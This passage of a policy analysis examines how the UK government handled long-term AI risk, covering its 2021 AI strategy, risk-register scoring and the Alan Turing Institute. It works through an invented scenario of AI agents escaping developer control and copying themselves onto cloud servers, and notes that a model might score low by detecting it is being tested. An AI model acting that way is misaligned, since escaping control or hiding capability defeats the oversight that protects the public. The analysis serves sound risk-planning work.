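No Cabinet minister became answerable for long-term AI risk. Two secretaries of state signed the foreword, one for business and one for digital policy. Delivery fell to the Office for AI, a small unit whose task on long-term risk was to "coordinate" other departments. It could arrange meetings and ask for papers, but it had to persuade departments with their own budgets and priorities. Compared with the nuclear-safety sequence in the 2019 notes, the government had recognised the risk but had not made anyone responsible for it.

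The strategy contains two versions of its action on catastrophic risks. In the governance chapter, officials would work with security experts, defence and leading researchers on how to "anticipate and prevent" such risks. In the summary, the same people would look for public sector actions that "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks". Mitigating a catastrophe is a weaker aim than preventing one, and advancing AI is a separate aim. The difference may be a drafting accident, but it left officials with two different instructions.

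### The space given to growth and adoption

The strategy has three main chapters, or "pillars". The first two, on investing in the AI sector and spreading AI through the economy, take up about 28 pages. The third, on governance, takes up about 12, including one on long-term risk. Of the 39 actions in the summary, two concern long-term safety or catastrophe. Most of the rest cover areas such as skills, visas, data, trade and finance.

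Page counts are a crude measure, because an economic strategy will naturally be mostly about the economy and a short passage can have a large effect if it creates a duty or a budget. This passage created neither, so its effect depended on what officials chose to do afterwards.

### The promises and their results

Ministers followed the sentence on AGI with several specific promises. The table lists the main ones and the promised White Paper on AI regulation. "Kept" means the government did what it had promised, even if late. "Changed" means a different document or body took over the task. "Untraceable" means ministers didn't promise to publish anything that would let an outsider check whether they had done the task.

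| Promise in September 2021 | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Ministry of Defence would publish a Defence AI Strategy and its approach to using AI, within three months | It published both in June 2022 | Kept, six months late |
| The government would publish a White Paper on AI regulation in early 2022 | It did so in March 2023 | Kept, about a year late |
| A National Resilience Strategy would review the approach to emerging technologies | The government published a Resilience Framework in December 2022 | Changed |
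| The government would monitor AI progress more closely and set up horizon scanning for AI safety within six months | The 2023 White Paper proposed horizon scanning as a central function | Changed |
| The Office for AI would coordinate assessment of long-term safety and risks | The White Paper proposed central risk assessment, and the Office later lost its separate identity | Untraceable under the Office, then changed |
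| Research on AI theory would support safety | Ministers had set no sum or measure for safety | Untraceable |
| Officials would consider AI as a top-level security issue | Security chiefs later spoke publicly about loss of control | Kept eventually, start date unknown |
| Officials would work with security experts and researchers on catastrophic risks | A taskforce took this up in 2023 | Changed |

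The defence promise is the clearest success, but it described work already in progress, since the Ministry of Defence had told the Lords in February 2021 that it was preparing an AI strategy. Alongside the Defence AI Strategy, the ministry published ethical principles for the armed forces' own use of AI. These matter for weapons and military decisions but do not limit civilian companies training general-purpose models.

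The government replaced the promised resilience strategy with a framework for emergencies of every kind. Good general planning is useful against AI risks, as advocates of resilience argue, but it is a different task from reviewing how the state handles emerging technologies. The framework's publication does not prove that anyone carried out such a review. Rating particular AI dangers was a job for the risk register, not the framework.

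The White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, left regulation to existing regulators and proposed central government functions to support them, including risk assessment and horizon scanning. Under the 2021 timetable, horizon scanning for AI safety should have been running by March 2022. Ministers were proposing such a function a year later, so the earlier arrangements were probably missing or too weak. A small team may, however, have been briefing ministers without publishing anything.

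In a Lords debate in July 2023, less than four months after the White Paper appeared, a peer said it had in some respects been "overtaken by events" and that the government seemed to be rethinking parts of its strategy (Parallel Parliament, 2023). The peer also said that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, had shown how fast the technology was advancing, and that questions about existential risk had "resurfaced".

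The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, created in 2023, has absorbed the Office for AI into a larger directorate for AI policy. The Office explained on its old web page that officials would stop using the separate brand because AI had become "central to the wider work of the department and government". That is plausible, since a whole directorate has more staff and senior attention than a small unit. But the Office had also been responsible for overseeing the strategy, and without a separate Office, outsiders no longer had an obvious place to ask what had happened to a particular promise.

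In 2021 ministers promised to publish a set of indicators at regular intervals, to hold themselves to account. A witness who sat on a board with the Department for Education later told a UK Parliament committee, "I cannot tell you what is happening with these sorts of strategic elements". The witness meant skills and training, which had far more money and detail behind them than long-term risk did. Nobody had promised to publish the assessment of long-term risk, so an ordinary reader had little chance of following it if a well-connected adviser could not follow the work on skills.

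The research promise is untraceable for a different reason. Ministers wrote that the National AI Research and Innovation Programme's "emphasis on AI theory will support safety", but there was no sum set aside for safety and no test of what counted as safety work. Officials could therefore list almost any grant for AI theory as a promise kept. Theory might well support safety, for example by explaining why a network generalises in one way and not another. It might equally help developers build stronger models, and the 2019 notes' author came to have this worry about public funding.

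The wording on security is also ambiguous. Central government would "consider narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue". Ministers had already called AI a "top-level economic, security, health and wellbeing priority" in the introduction, where they were writing about the UK's need to be competitive. A top-level security issue could therefore equally mean falling behind China or losing control of a machine.

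By 2025, security officials were explicitly concerned about control of AI. The House of Lords Library quotes a threat update in which the Director General of MI5, the domestic security service, warned of future risks from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". It is harder to say when officials began considering these risks, because much of their work is secret.

Ministers also promised to use the National Security and Investment Act against "potentially concerning actors". The Act lets them block or set conditions on certain purchases of companies and technology. They can use it to stop a hostile buyer from acquiring a British AI firm, but not to control how safely the firm trains its models.

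The table shows that when the strategy promised a named document, the government usually published it. The same is true elsewhere in the governance chapter. By the end of 2021, officials had published the promised roadmap for AI assurance, which is about checking that AI systems can be trusted, and a first version of a standard for transparency about government algorithms. It is harder to tell what became of the promises to coordinate, consider and monitor, partly because documents are easier to find than changes in how officials think. But ministers chose which promises would come with a document, and they did not promise one on long-term AI risk.

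### A sentence without a programme, or a mandate

Sceptics can read the 2021 sentence as a statement that committed the government to nothing. The government gave it no budget or minister, left most of the related promises vague, and then let the responsible office be absorbed into a larger one. The timing also supports this reading, because a sentence that was driving policy should have left signs of a programme in the 14 months before ChatGPT. The documents officials published in that period, such as the Defence AI Strategy and the assurance roadmap, dealt mainly with nearer-term problems. The large public commitments came in 2023, when millions of people had used a language model and newspapers were again discussing existential risk.

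The sentence had not persuaded Parliament either. Before the July 2023 debate, the House of Lords Library (2023) was still explaining to peers how narrow AI differs from AGI. The following month, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023) described AI as ubiquitous but said it should not be viewed as "capable of supplanting humans in all areas of society".

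The other reading is that the sentence gave officials permission to work on AGI. Civil servants cannot easily spend time on a subject that ministers regard as science fiction, and a junior official takes a risk by being the first to raise it. Once the government has said in a strategy presented to Parliament that it takes AGI seriously, an official can quote the strategy when asking for staff, a meeting with the security services or a research budget. On this reading, the lack of detail mattered less, because officials could use the text when an opportunity came.

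The best evidence for it is how closely the 2021 instructions resemble what the government did in 2023. Officials were to evaluate "technical expertise in government" and the value of research infrastructure, and to work on catastrophic risks with national security, defence and leading researchers. The 2023 taskforce recruited AI researchers into government, gave them access to computing power and worked with the security services. Ministers had also said nothing about AGI in February 2021 but made a clear statement about it that September, well before ChatGPT was released, so somebody inside or close to government had evidently persuaded them by then.

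But a resemblance does not show that one caused the other. Any government that became alarmed about AI in 2023 would have wanted technical staff, computers and advice from its intelligence agencies, whether or not it had consulted its earlier strategy. Showing that the sentence served as a mandate would require something like a spending request or a submission to ministers that relied on it. Such papers rarely become public until years later.

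The available evidence suggests that the sceptical reading is more accurate for the first 14 months. The sentence may have made the later work easier to begin, since ministers in 2023 did not have to reverse an earlier position or explain why the subject had become respectable. That benefit was modest, but it required almost no money or effort. The 2021 strategy was not a case of early preparation, because the things that take longest to build, such as expert teams and access to models, mostly came later.

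The government eventually changed course far enough to draw the opposite complaint. In 2018 a Lords committee had treated superintelligence as a distraction from mundane risks. In February 2024, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee said that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. It wanted ministers to pay more attention to economic opportunities and to near-term security and social risks, and warned that the UK might otherwise come to depend on foreign companies for a critical technology.

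Ministers' language has changed less since 2021 than the institutions they oversee. In January 2026, a minister answering a question in the Lords about superintelligence said that the government would "remain vigilant and prepare for new AI risks", according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. This commits the government to no more than the 2021 sentence did. But the minister also said that findings from the AI Security Institute, which did not exist in 2021, would inform regulators.

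## How the UK's risk register handles unlikely catastrophes

When ministers promised in 2021 to assess long-term AI risks, the UK already had a system for assessing disasters that might never happen. Officials keep a classified National Security Risk Assessment of the most serious dangers to the country, and publish a less sensitive version as the National Risk Register. They use the assessment to decide which emergencies to plan for, so whether they include AI and how they describe it can affect what the government prepares for.

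### How officials score a risk

The government published the latest register on 14 July 2026. It contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

Every risk has a lead government department, usually the one that deals with the subject day to day. For example, the health department leads on pandemics. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the lead department assesses the risk and must make sure there are plans for responding to it and recovering from it.

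The department then chooses a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) told departments to base their scenarios on evidence such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent. Using a worst case for every risk stops officials from comparing the best case for one with the worst case for another.

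Officials next assess the likelihood that the scenario will happen within a fixed period. This period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only two for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber-attacks, because those threats can change much faster.

| Likelihood score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 5 | More than 25% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
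| 1 | Less than 0.2% |

Officials also score impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). They consider effects on human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment, and base the score mainly on the most severe ones. A disease that killed thousands of people would not get a low score just because it did no environmental damage.

Panels of outside experts, each with an independent chair, review the results. Officials then plot each risk on a grid of likelihood against impact. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. A national power outage is much less likely but also scores 5 for impact.

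Officials use the scores and scenarios in planning. The Cabinet Office describes an internal exercise that checks 23 national response capabilities against planning assumptions drawn from the worst cases. If a danger has no scenario, officials have nothing specific to check those capabilities against.

### Trying to score a loss of control

An invented example shows what would happen if a department put an AI loss of control through this process.

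The department would first have to decide what kind of event it meant. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes three degrees of severity. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but falls below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. A "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent.

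A deviation would be too small for a national register. Officials might exclude a strict loss of control as a highly unlikely extreme, although nobody has shown that it is highly unlikely. That leaves a bounded loss of control, which covers many different events. Suppose the department chooses a scenario in which AI agents escape a developer's control and copy themselves onto rented cloud computers. The agents, and the emergency shutdowns needed to remove them, disrupt hospitals and payment systems for ten days, and 300 people die.

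The break-in at Hugging Face is some precedent for the first part of this scenario, but not for the deaths or the ten days of disruption. Another department could reasonably choose covert sabotage of a power grid instead, and that scenario would receive different scores.

The department must then choose between a two-year and a five-year window. The scenario looks like an accident, which would get five years, because nobody in it intends any harm. But officials use the two-year window for malicious threats because those change quickly, and AI agents also change quickly. If a criminal had told the agents to escape, the same event would clearly get two years. The choice of window often changes the score, as the table shows for risks with a constant annual probability.

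| Annual chance | Chance in two years (score) | Chance in five years (score) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.06% (1) | 0.15% (1) |
| 0.3% | 0.6% (2) | 1.5% (3) |
| 1.5% | 3.0% (3) | 7.3% (4) |
| 6% | 11.6% (4) | 26.6% (5) |

The department still needs to put an annual chance in the table, but it has no base rate (a record of how often such events happen). The world has gone about four years since the release of ChatGPT without a disaster like this one, but that is only weak evidence that the annual chance is low. Even if it were 53%, there would be about a 5% chance of four years in a row without a disaster (0.47⁴). The record also mostly covers older, less capable systems.

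Officials could instead ask experts to estimate the risk. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes an exercise in which 64 experts in AI and governance applied the UK's method to Australia. They put the chance of a harmful loss of control over AI within five years at 10–20%, which would score 4 on the UK's likelihood scale. The article concludes that the risk is comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence.

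That comparison is weak because the experts estimated the chance of an event causing more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in economic costs, while UK officials score the chance of the whole worst-case scenario. An accident that kills ten people is much more likely than one that kills 300, so the department couldn't simply copy the Australian figure into its own assessment. And a more sceptical expert, who put the chance at 0.1%, would give the scenario a likelihood score of 1.

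Engineers estimate the odds of nuclear power station accidents that have never happened. They break each accident into steps, estimate the odds of each step and combine the results. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar method for AI. It criticises current assessments for often relying on selective testing and undocumented assumptions.

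For the invented scenario, the department might estimate a 10% chance that agents escape within five years, a 20% chance that they then avoid removal for long enough to spread, and a 15% chance that they then cause the disruption described. Multiplying these gives 0.3%, for a score of 2. But the true figure would be about 8% if every estimate were three times too low, and about 0.01% if every estimate were three times too high, so the score could be anything from 1 to 4. Breaking the event into steps is still useful, because officials can see which assumptions matter and which ones they could test.

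Impact is a little easier to score once the department has made up its scenario. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) scores 201 to 1,000 deaths as 4 and anything above that as 5. The 300 deaths would score 4, but a department that had imagined a longer hospital outage might easily have reached 5. With an impact of 4 or 5 and a likelihood anywhere from 1 to 4, the event could fall in eight of the grid's 25 squares.

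### What the grid cannot show

The top impact score has no upper limit. An event that killed 2,000 people would get a 5, the same score as one that killed all 69 million people in the UK. The lowest likelihood score is similarly broad, since chances of one in 600 and one in a million both score 1.

This can make the grid a poor guide to priorities. For example, a 10% chance of 2,000 deaths and a 0.1% chance of 69 million deaths both score 5 for impact, but the first scores 4 for likelihood and the second scores 1. The expected number of deaths is 200 for the first risk and 69,000 for the second.

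The ceiling makes sense because the grid was designed for emergency planning. Beyond a certain number of deaths, every hospital and mortuary would be overwhelmed, so a score of 6 would not help officials write a better plan. But it might matter to a minister deciding how much to spend on prevention, so it would be a mistake to use the grid for that decision.

The five-year horizon can also leave too little time to prepare. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% over the next five years but 10% over the ten years after that. Officials would correctly give it a likelihood score of 1 today. They could raise the score later, but some preparations, such as making hospitals less dependent on a few computer systems, could take more than five years.

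### The criticisms of 2021

Two reports had criticised the government's handling of extreme risks by the end of 2021. The first, *Future Proof* (Ord and Mercer, 2021), came out in June, three months before the National AI Strategy. Toby Ord was an Oxford researcher who had advised the Cabinet Office, and Angus Mercer was a former government adviser who ran the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank.

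They proposed a chief risk officer for the government and a system in which departments would manage their own risks, a central office would challenge them, and independent auditors would check both. They also wanted more people with technical knowledge of AI in government.

The proposal for outside challenge is particularly relevant to AI. A lead department knows its subject best, but it may also have reasons to play down a danger. The department that would naturally lead on the risk of losing control of AI is also responsible for helping the AI industry grow. Expert panels can question the department's risk scores, but they don't run it or control its budget.

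A House of Lords committee published the second report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, in December 2021, after more than a year on the subject. It heard from 85 witnesses and received 99 written submissions, according to CSIC's *Government responds select committee report considering risk assessment and risk planning*. In the UK Parliament's *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*, the committee called the risk management system "deficient and too inflexible" and the government's approach centralised and opaque.

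The committee's main complaint was that officials spent too much effort trying to forecast and reduce separate risks when they should have been building general resilience, as PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks* explains. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend a similar strategy for AI. But general resilience cannot replace all specific planning. Somebody still has to know how to find and shut down a runaway AI system, which plans for other disasters, such as floods, don't cover.

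Like Ord and Mercer, the committee wanted a chief risk officer. CSIC, an engineering centre at Cambridge University, described the government's formal reply as very positive. When the Lords debated the report in January 2023, the minister said that the committee and a review by the Royal Academy of Engineering had both influenced changes to the classified assessment. The length of the forecast remained contentious. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), Lord Clement-Jones interrupts the minister to ask whether officials would look further ahead than five years.

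A speaker in the same debate listed AGI and climate change as "generational" risks that the system had handled badly. The speaker also quoted Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic: "If you take a two year outlook, you get the wrong answer" (Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023)).

The government has since adopted parts of this advice. The Cabinet Office now has a directorate responsible for both long-term resilience and crisis response. It has also promised independent panels to examine preparations for the largest emergencies, and it ran a pilot in December 2025, four years after the committee reported. Officials cover risks beyond the five-year horizon, including AI, in a separate document and have left the main method unchanged.

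### AI as a chronic risk

UK planners divide risks into acute and chronic ones. Acute risks are discrete events, such as major fires or terrorist attacks, that need an emergency response. Chronic risks are continuing pressures that gradually damage the economy, security or people's way of life.

AI first appeared in the register in 2023. Tech Monitor reported that the government described AI's risks as "spanning chronic and acute", with examples such as more harmful misinformation and weaker economic competitiveness. Despite that wording, officials classed AI as a chronic risk and did not score it.

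In July 2025 the UK government published the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, its first separate study of chronic risks. The chapter on technology has an entry on the "use and capability" of AI, next to entries on dependence on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies. The analysis covers AI at greater length and over a longer time frame than the risk register could, but it does not include a scored emergency for planners to prepare for.

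In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not answer yes or no. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he says that AI is listed as a chronic risk and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which includes loss of control. Officials had therefore written some scenarios by then, but the public cannot see them or judge their quality.

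The July 2026 edition kept AI in the chronic group but added several emergencies in which AI could play a part, including a cyber-attack on water infrastructure and interference in democracy. Another new entry, "digital resilience failure", draws on the global IT outage of July 2024. Some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. In its guide to the new edition, the government notes that AI can make cyber-attacks faster and easier to launch, but it does not list loss of control among the additions. The classified assessment may contain more, since the government leaves some highly sensitive subjects out of the public version.

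Because AI is labelled a chronic risk, departments responsible for acute risks must now show how it and other chronic risks could cause or worsen their emergencies. The department responsible for the water scenario, for instance, should consider attackers who use AI. This is a reasonable way to plan for AI as a tool that makes familiar dangers worse. It works less well for an emergency that begins inside an AI company and spreads through several sectors at once, because each department could plan only for its own part, leaving no plan for the whole emergency.

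### The case for an acute entry

A sudden loss of control would fit the government's definition of an acute risk because it would start at a particular time and officials would have to respond within days or hours. In October 2026, ministers said a major incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

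Listing the risk as acute would also require one department to take responsibility for it, write down a scenario and defend that scenario to outside experts. Officials would have to check whether the country's response capabilities could cope. The scores would be unreliable, but most of the benefit would come from producing them.

The best argument for keeping AI in the chronic group is that people might lose control slowly. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A*, an interviewee warns that the most dangerous possibility is losing control so gradually that nobody notices until it is too late. An emergency plan would be of little use if no single event triggered it. Officials would do better to track how much important work people had handed to AI and whether they could still take it back.

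Sudden and gradual loss of control need different plans, so officials don't have to choose between them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats them as separate risks and traces a separate path to harm for each. The UK government already separates chronic from acute risks in other areas. It classes climate change as chronic, and floods and heatwaves as acute. Its Chronic Risks Analysis covers changes in the nature of terrorism and cyber threats, while the register covers terrorist attacks and cyber-attacks. Keeping the broad effects of AI in the chronic group and adding a sudden loss of control to the acute one would be consistent with this approach.

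A minister could mistake an invented likelihood score for a measurement, or a department could write one bad scenario and plan around it for years. Officials could reduce the first danger by publishing a range of scores and explaining that they rest on judgement. The second is harder to avoid, and it has already happened with a much better understood risk.

### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

Before Covid-19, other governments admired the UK's system for assessing risks. But British officials, who were mostly expecting influenza, thought that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people. According to the peer who opened the Lords debate, Covid-19 had killed some 211,000 by January 2023 (Parallel Parliament (2023)), more than 2,000 times the officials' upper estimate.

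The Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, published in July 2024, that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was written for influenza. It put too little emphasis on preventing the disease from spreading, so the country was better prepared to cope with large numbers of sick people than to run mass testing and contact tracing. The inquiry recommended that governments rely less on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range.

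The Cabinet Office now accepts that its scenario was based on influenza and says planning covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. It is also reviewing the whole risk assessment method, including whether to consider several scenarios for each risk. Officials expect to introduce the changes from 2027.

An AI plan could go wrong in the same way. Suppose officials planned for a criminal gang that used AI to attack hospitals. They might reasonably assume that the gang wanted money, that police could arrest its members, and that hospitals could use AI tools to find and remove the malware. Any of these assumptions could be wrong if the attackers were instead AI agents that had escaped from their developer. There might be nobody to arrest, and the hospitals' tools might run on the same model as the agents. Backup records and paper procedures would help in both cases, but other parts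 of the plan could waste time.

The comparison with Covid-19 has limits. Coronaviruses had already caused deadly outbreaks of SARS and MERS, so planners had evidence for a better planning scenario but made too little use of it. For AI, they have laboratory tests and a few incidents, and there is a lot of disagreement, so they are more likely to choose the wrong scenario even if they do their work well.

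Putting a risk on the register can still help officials prepare. Because of influenza planning, they entered the pandemic with a designated owner for the risk, a strategy and some stockpiles, although much of the planning fitted badly. As of July 2026, the public record contains no equivalent national plan for a loss of control over AI. If officials write one, they will have to relax the usual demand for precedent, or they could end up waiting for the first disaster. They could start with the failures researchers have already produced in tests and the incident at Hugging Face.

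## What national research bodies could study, and the Alan Turing Institute's record

Officials can't score the risk of losing control over AI, or plan for it, without evidence about what models can do and how they fail. Companies and universities already produce some of this evidence. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* reports that in July 2025 Kyle, then the technology secretary, wanted the institute, the UK's national body for data science and AI, to do research that industry could not or would not do. That is a sensible rule for deciding what a public body should add.

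### Eight kinds of research

| Research | Question | Method | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring and forecasting progress | How fast are models improving at tasks that matter for safety? | Give each new model the same tests and fit a trend | A regular forecast with a margin of error |
| Theory of alignment | When does training give a system the aims its developers intended? | Mathematical proofs and small experiments | Better training methods, or proof that a method can't work |
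| Interpretability | What is happening inside a model when it gives an answer? | Trace and alter the activity in its network | Tools for detecting deception |
| Testing dangerous capabilities | Could this model help someone make a weapon, or evade its operators? | Experts set it tasks and try to defeat its safeguards | A confidential report to the developer and ministers |
| Verifying developers' claims | Did the company do what it said it did? | Inspect records and repeat the company's tests | An audit |
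| Studying incidents | What went wrong, and could it happen elsewhere? | Collect logs, interview staff and reconstruct events | An investigation report |
| Scenario exercises | Who would do what in an emergency? | Officials and companies act out a crisis | A list of gaps in the plans |
| Resilience of essential services | How would hospitals, banks and power grids cope? | Map what they depend on and practise working without it | Backups and repairs |

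The state has its clearest advantage in testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, because it holds the classified weapons knowledge that some tests require. University researchers who found that a model could help someone make a nerve agent could not safely publish the details, so they would have little to show for their work.

It is also hard for outsiders to verify developers' claims. If a company says it kept a new model disconnected from the internet during training, customers cannot check, and the company will not let a competitor look. A public inspector could examine the network records in confidence, and Parliament could give the inspector a legal right to see them.

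Incident investigators need similar powers. After a plane crash, the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch can collect the wreckage and require witnesses to give evidence, and it aims to prevent future crashes rather than assign blame. An AI company that investigates its own accident has a reason to leave out embarrassing details, and an academic has no right to see the company's logs. The government took a step towards this in its 2026 Budget, which included £40m for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

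A hospital can test its own backup systems, but it can't easily tell whether the local ambulance service and the bank that pays its staff rely on the same AI model. Central government is better placed to identify these shared dependencies, and only ministers can order several departments to rehearse a failure together.

The state has less reason to do alignment theory itself. Mathematicians need time and colleagues more than confidential information, and universities can provide that time and those colleagues. The state's main role is to fund the work, because companies earn very little from published theorems. Companies have the advantage in interpretability because they hold the internal settings, or "weights", of the largest models. Academics can study open models, but their findings may not apply to bigger, closed ones. A government could help by negotiating access to the closed models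 and paying for computers.

Companies and charities already publish many measurements of AI progress, but companies can choose which results to publish, and charities can run out of money partway through a series. A public body could give every leading model, including unreleased ones, the same tests for ten years, and it would have a duty to tell ministers what it found.

### How a monitoring unit could work

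In 2021 the UK government promised a "more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI", but ministers did not say how they would measure that progress. A hypothetical unit illustrates what keeping the promise could involve.

The unit starts by collecting 200 computer-hacking tasks, paying skilled people to complete them, and recording how long each task takes. It keeps the tasks secret so that companies can't train their models on them. Every six months, it gives the tasks to the best model it can obtain and estimates the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A score of four hours means the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person four hours. Some independent evaluators already use measures like this.

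After two years, the unit has five scores.

| Months since the first test | Score (hours) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 3.5 |
| 18 | 9.2 |
| 24 | 15.0 |

The scores have roughly doubled at each test. To fit a trend, the unit takes the base-2 logarithm of each score, so that every doubling becomes a step of one, and finds the straight line that comes closest to the points:

log₂(score) = 0.01 + 0.166 × months

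The score therefore doubles about every six months (1 ÷ 0.166). If this trend continues, the score will be 32 hours at the next test and 63 hours in a year.

A line based on only five points is very uncertain, so the unit also reports a margin of error. If future scores scatter around the trend as the first five did, there is a 90% chance the next one will be between 21 and 48 hours. For the test in a year, the range is 39 to 101 hours. Both ranges assume the trend does not change, but a new training method could speed it up or a chip shortage could slow it down, so the real uncertainty is larger.

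Ministers then have to choose the score at which they want a warning. Suppose security advisers think that a model scoring 40 hours could attack a hospital network without human help, and that hospitals would need nine months to improve their defences. At one doubling every six months, nine months is one and a half doublings. The unit should therefore warn ministers when the score reaches 40 ÷ 2^1.5, or about 14 hours.

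The latest score is 15 hours, so the unit sends its warning, but slightly late. The score passed 14 hours between two tests, and the fitted line now reaches 40 hours in about eight months, one month less than the hospitals need. The unit could avoid this by testing more often or choosing a lower level. The doubling time matters even more. If scores were really doubling every four months, the right level would have been about 8 hours, and the unit should have sent its warning after the previous test.

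Each score also has its own error, because 200 tasks are only a sample of all possible hacking tasks. Suppose the true figure could be 1.5 times higher or lower than the score. A cautious statistician might want to wait until even the low estimate was above 14 hours, which would require a score of 21 hours. Waiting would use up about three and a half of the nine months. It would be better to warn ministers at 14 hours and tell them how uncertain the figure is.

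The warning could be two pages long, giving the score, the range, the likely date of reaching 40 hours and the reasons why all three might be wrong. Ministers could otherwise read it and do nothing, so they would have promised beforehand to reply within a month, either by starting work on the hospitals' defences or by publishing their reasons for not doing so.

The unit's scores could still mislead them. A score could be too low because the model detected that it was being tested, or because the testers hadn't given it the right tools. A score could also exaggerate the danger, because real networks are messier than test tasks and have people defending them. Once models can finish nearly all the tasks, the unit can say only that the score is higher than it can measure. It would have to write harder tasks before then, which is slow when each one takes a skilled person several weeks.

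### What the Turing was for

The government created the Alan Turing Institute as the national institute for data science, not to watch for dangers from AI, though it might seem an obvious home for such a unit. It opened in 2015, and its remit grew to include AI in 2017, according to the *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). EPSRC set up the institute with five universities and provides its core funding. An independent panel carried out the review.

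The 2021 strategy gave the Turing a modest role. The institute had helped the UK government write guidance on AI ethics and safety for the public sector in 2019, and ministers now wanted an updated version with interactive workbooks for public servants. The government did not name the institute in its promise to work on catastrophic risks, although some of the "leading researchers" it mentioned might have come from the Turing.

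The Turing did much other work. A dozen government departments used its ethics guidance, and its advice on how to explain decisions made with AI was, by its own account, the most cited in the world. It contributed to the Online Safety Bill, and in 2022 it became a core partner in the AI Standards Hub, which coordinates British work on technical standards. Its security partners included the Ministry of Defence, MI5 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In 2022 it opened the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, which published on open-source intelligence and on disinformation in the Russia-Ukraine war. Turing researchers also built one system to forecast Arctic sea ice and another to predict which patients will return to hospital.

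In March 2023 the Alan Turing Institute published a new strategy built around defence and national security, the environment, and health. In his foreword to the institute's *Turing 2.0* (2023), the chief executive, Sir Adrian Smith, listed the obstacles to AI's benefits as "overpromises, misleading claims, bias, transparency and misuse". These problems are real, but his list does not include AI systems that their developers can't control.

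### Missing large language models

Critics soon said that the institute had overlooked the most important development in its field. *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025) quotes a 2023 report in which the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, said that government advisers had missed transformers, the design behind modern language models, and their use in large language models until ChatGPT was headline news. The think tank also said that the latest AI strategies of the Turing, the University of Cambridge and the government made "little to no mention" of AGI or language models. Martin Goodson, then of the Royal Statistical Society, called the Turing "at best irrelevant" to the development of modern AI in the UK.

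In June 2023 Tony Blair and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, recommended winding down the institute's functions and creating a national AI laboratory, according to Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation new national AI laboratory*.

The Turing's strategy mentions GPT-3 and ChatGPT and praises their versatility, but when it was published, ChatGPT had been available for about four months and GPT-3 for almost three years. The institute could not have afforded to compete with the companies that trained these models. Although nobody had given it the job, it could have employed a few people to test each new model and tell ministers how quickly the models were improving.

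### Reviews, money and the turn to defence

The EPSRC panel did most of its work in 2023, while these arguments were going on. It praised the quality of the research but had serious concerns about how the institute was run. Each member of the board could veto decisions, although the founding universities no longer provided core funding. The panel found it hard to tell how the institute had spent its core grant. Some government departments trusted the institute's advice, but others told the panel that the institute could not always respond as fast as they needed.

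The panel also blamed the funders, because EPSRC had recently been giving the institute its core funding one year at a time, which made it risky to start longer projects. The panel recommended a settlement of at least £15m a year for five years or more, if the institute first met four conditions, on its governance, strategy, business plan and finances. In 2024 the institute received £100m of core funding, according to a statement by its chair, Doug Gurr, in Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down*.

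The argument about the institute's purpose continued despite the funding. That December, scores of staff wrote that they had lost confidence in the leadership. In 2025, managers planned to shut or transfer almost a quarter of the institute's 101 projects, according to Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*.

Kyle wanted a much larger change. In his July 2025 letter, he wrote that defence and national security "should form a core" of the institute's work, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up says think tank* (2025). He also wanted its other work to support this focus and strengthen the UK's own AI capabilities. The institute eventually closed, completed or spun out 78 projects that did not fit its new direction, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute fellowship programme boosted by $1m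 from Meta*.

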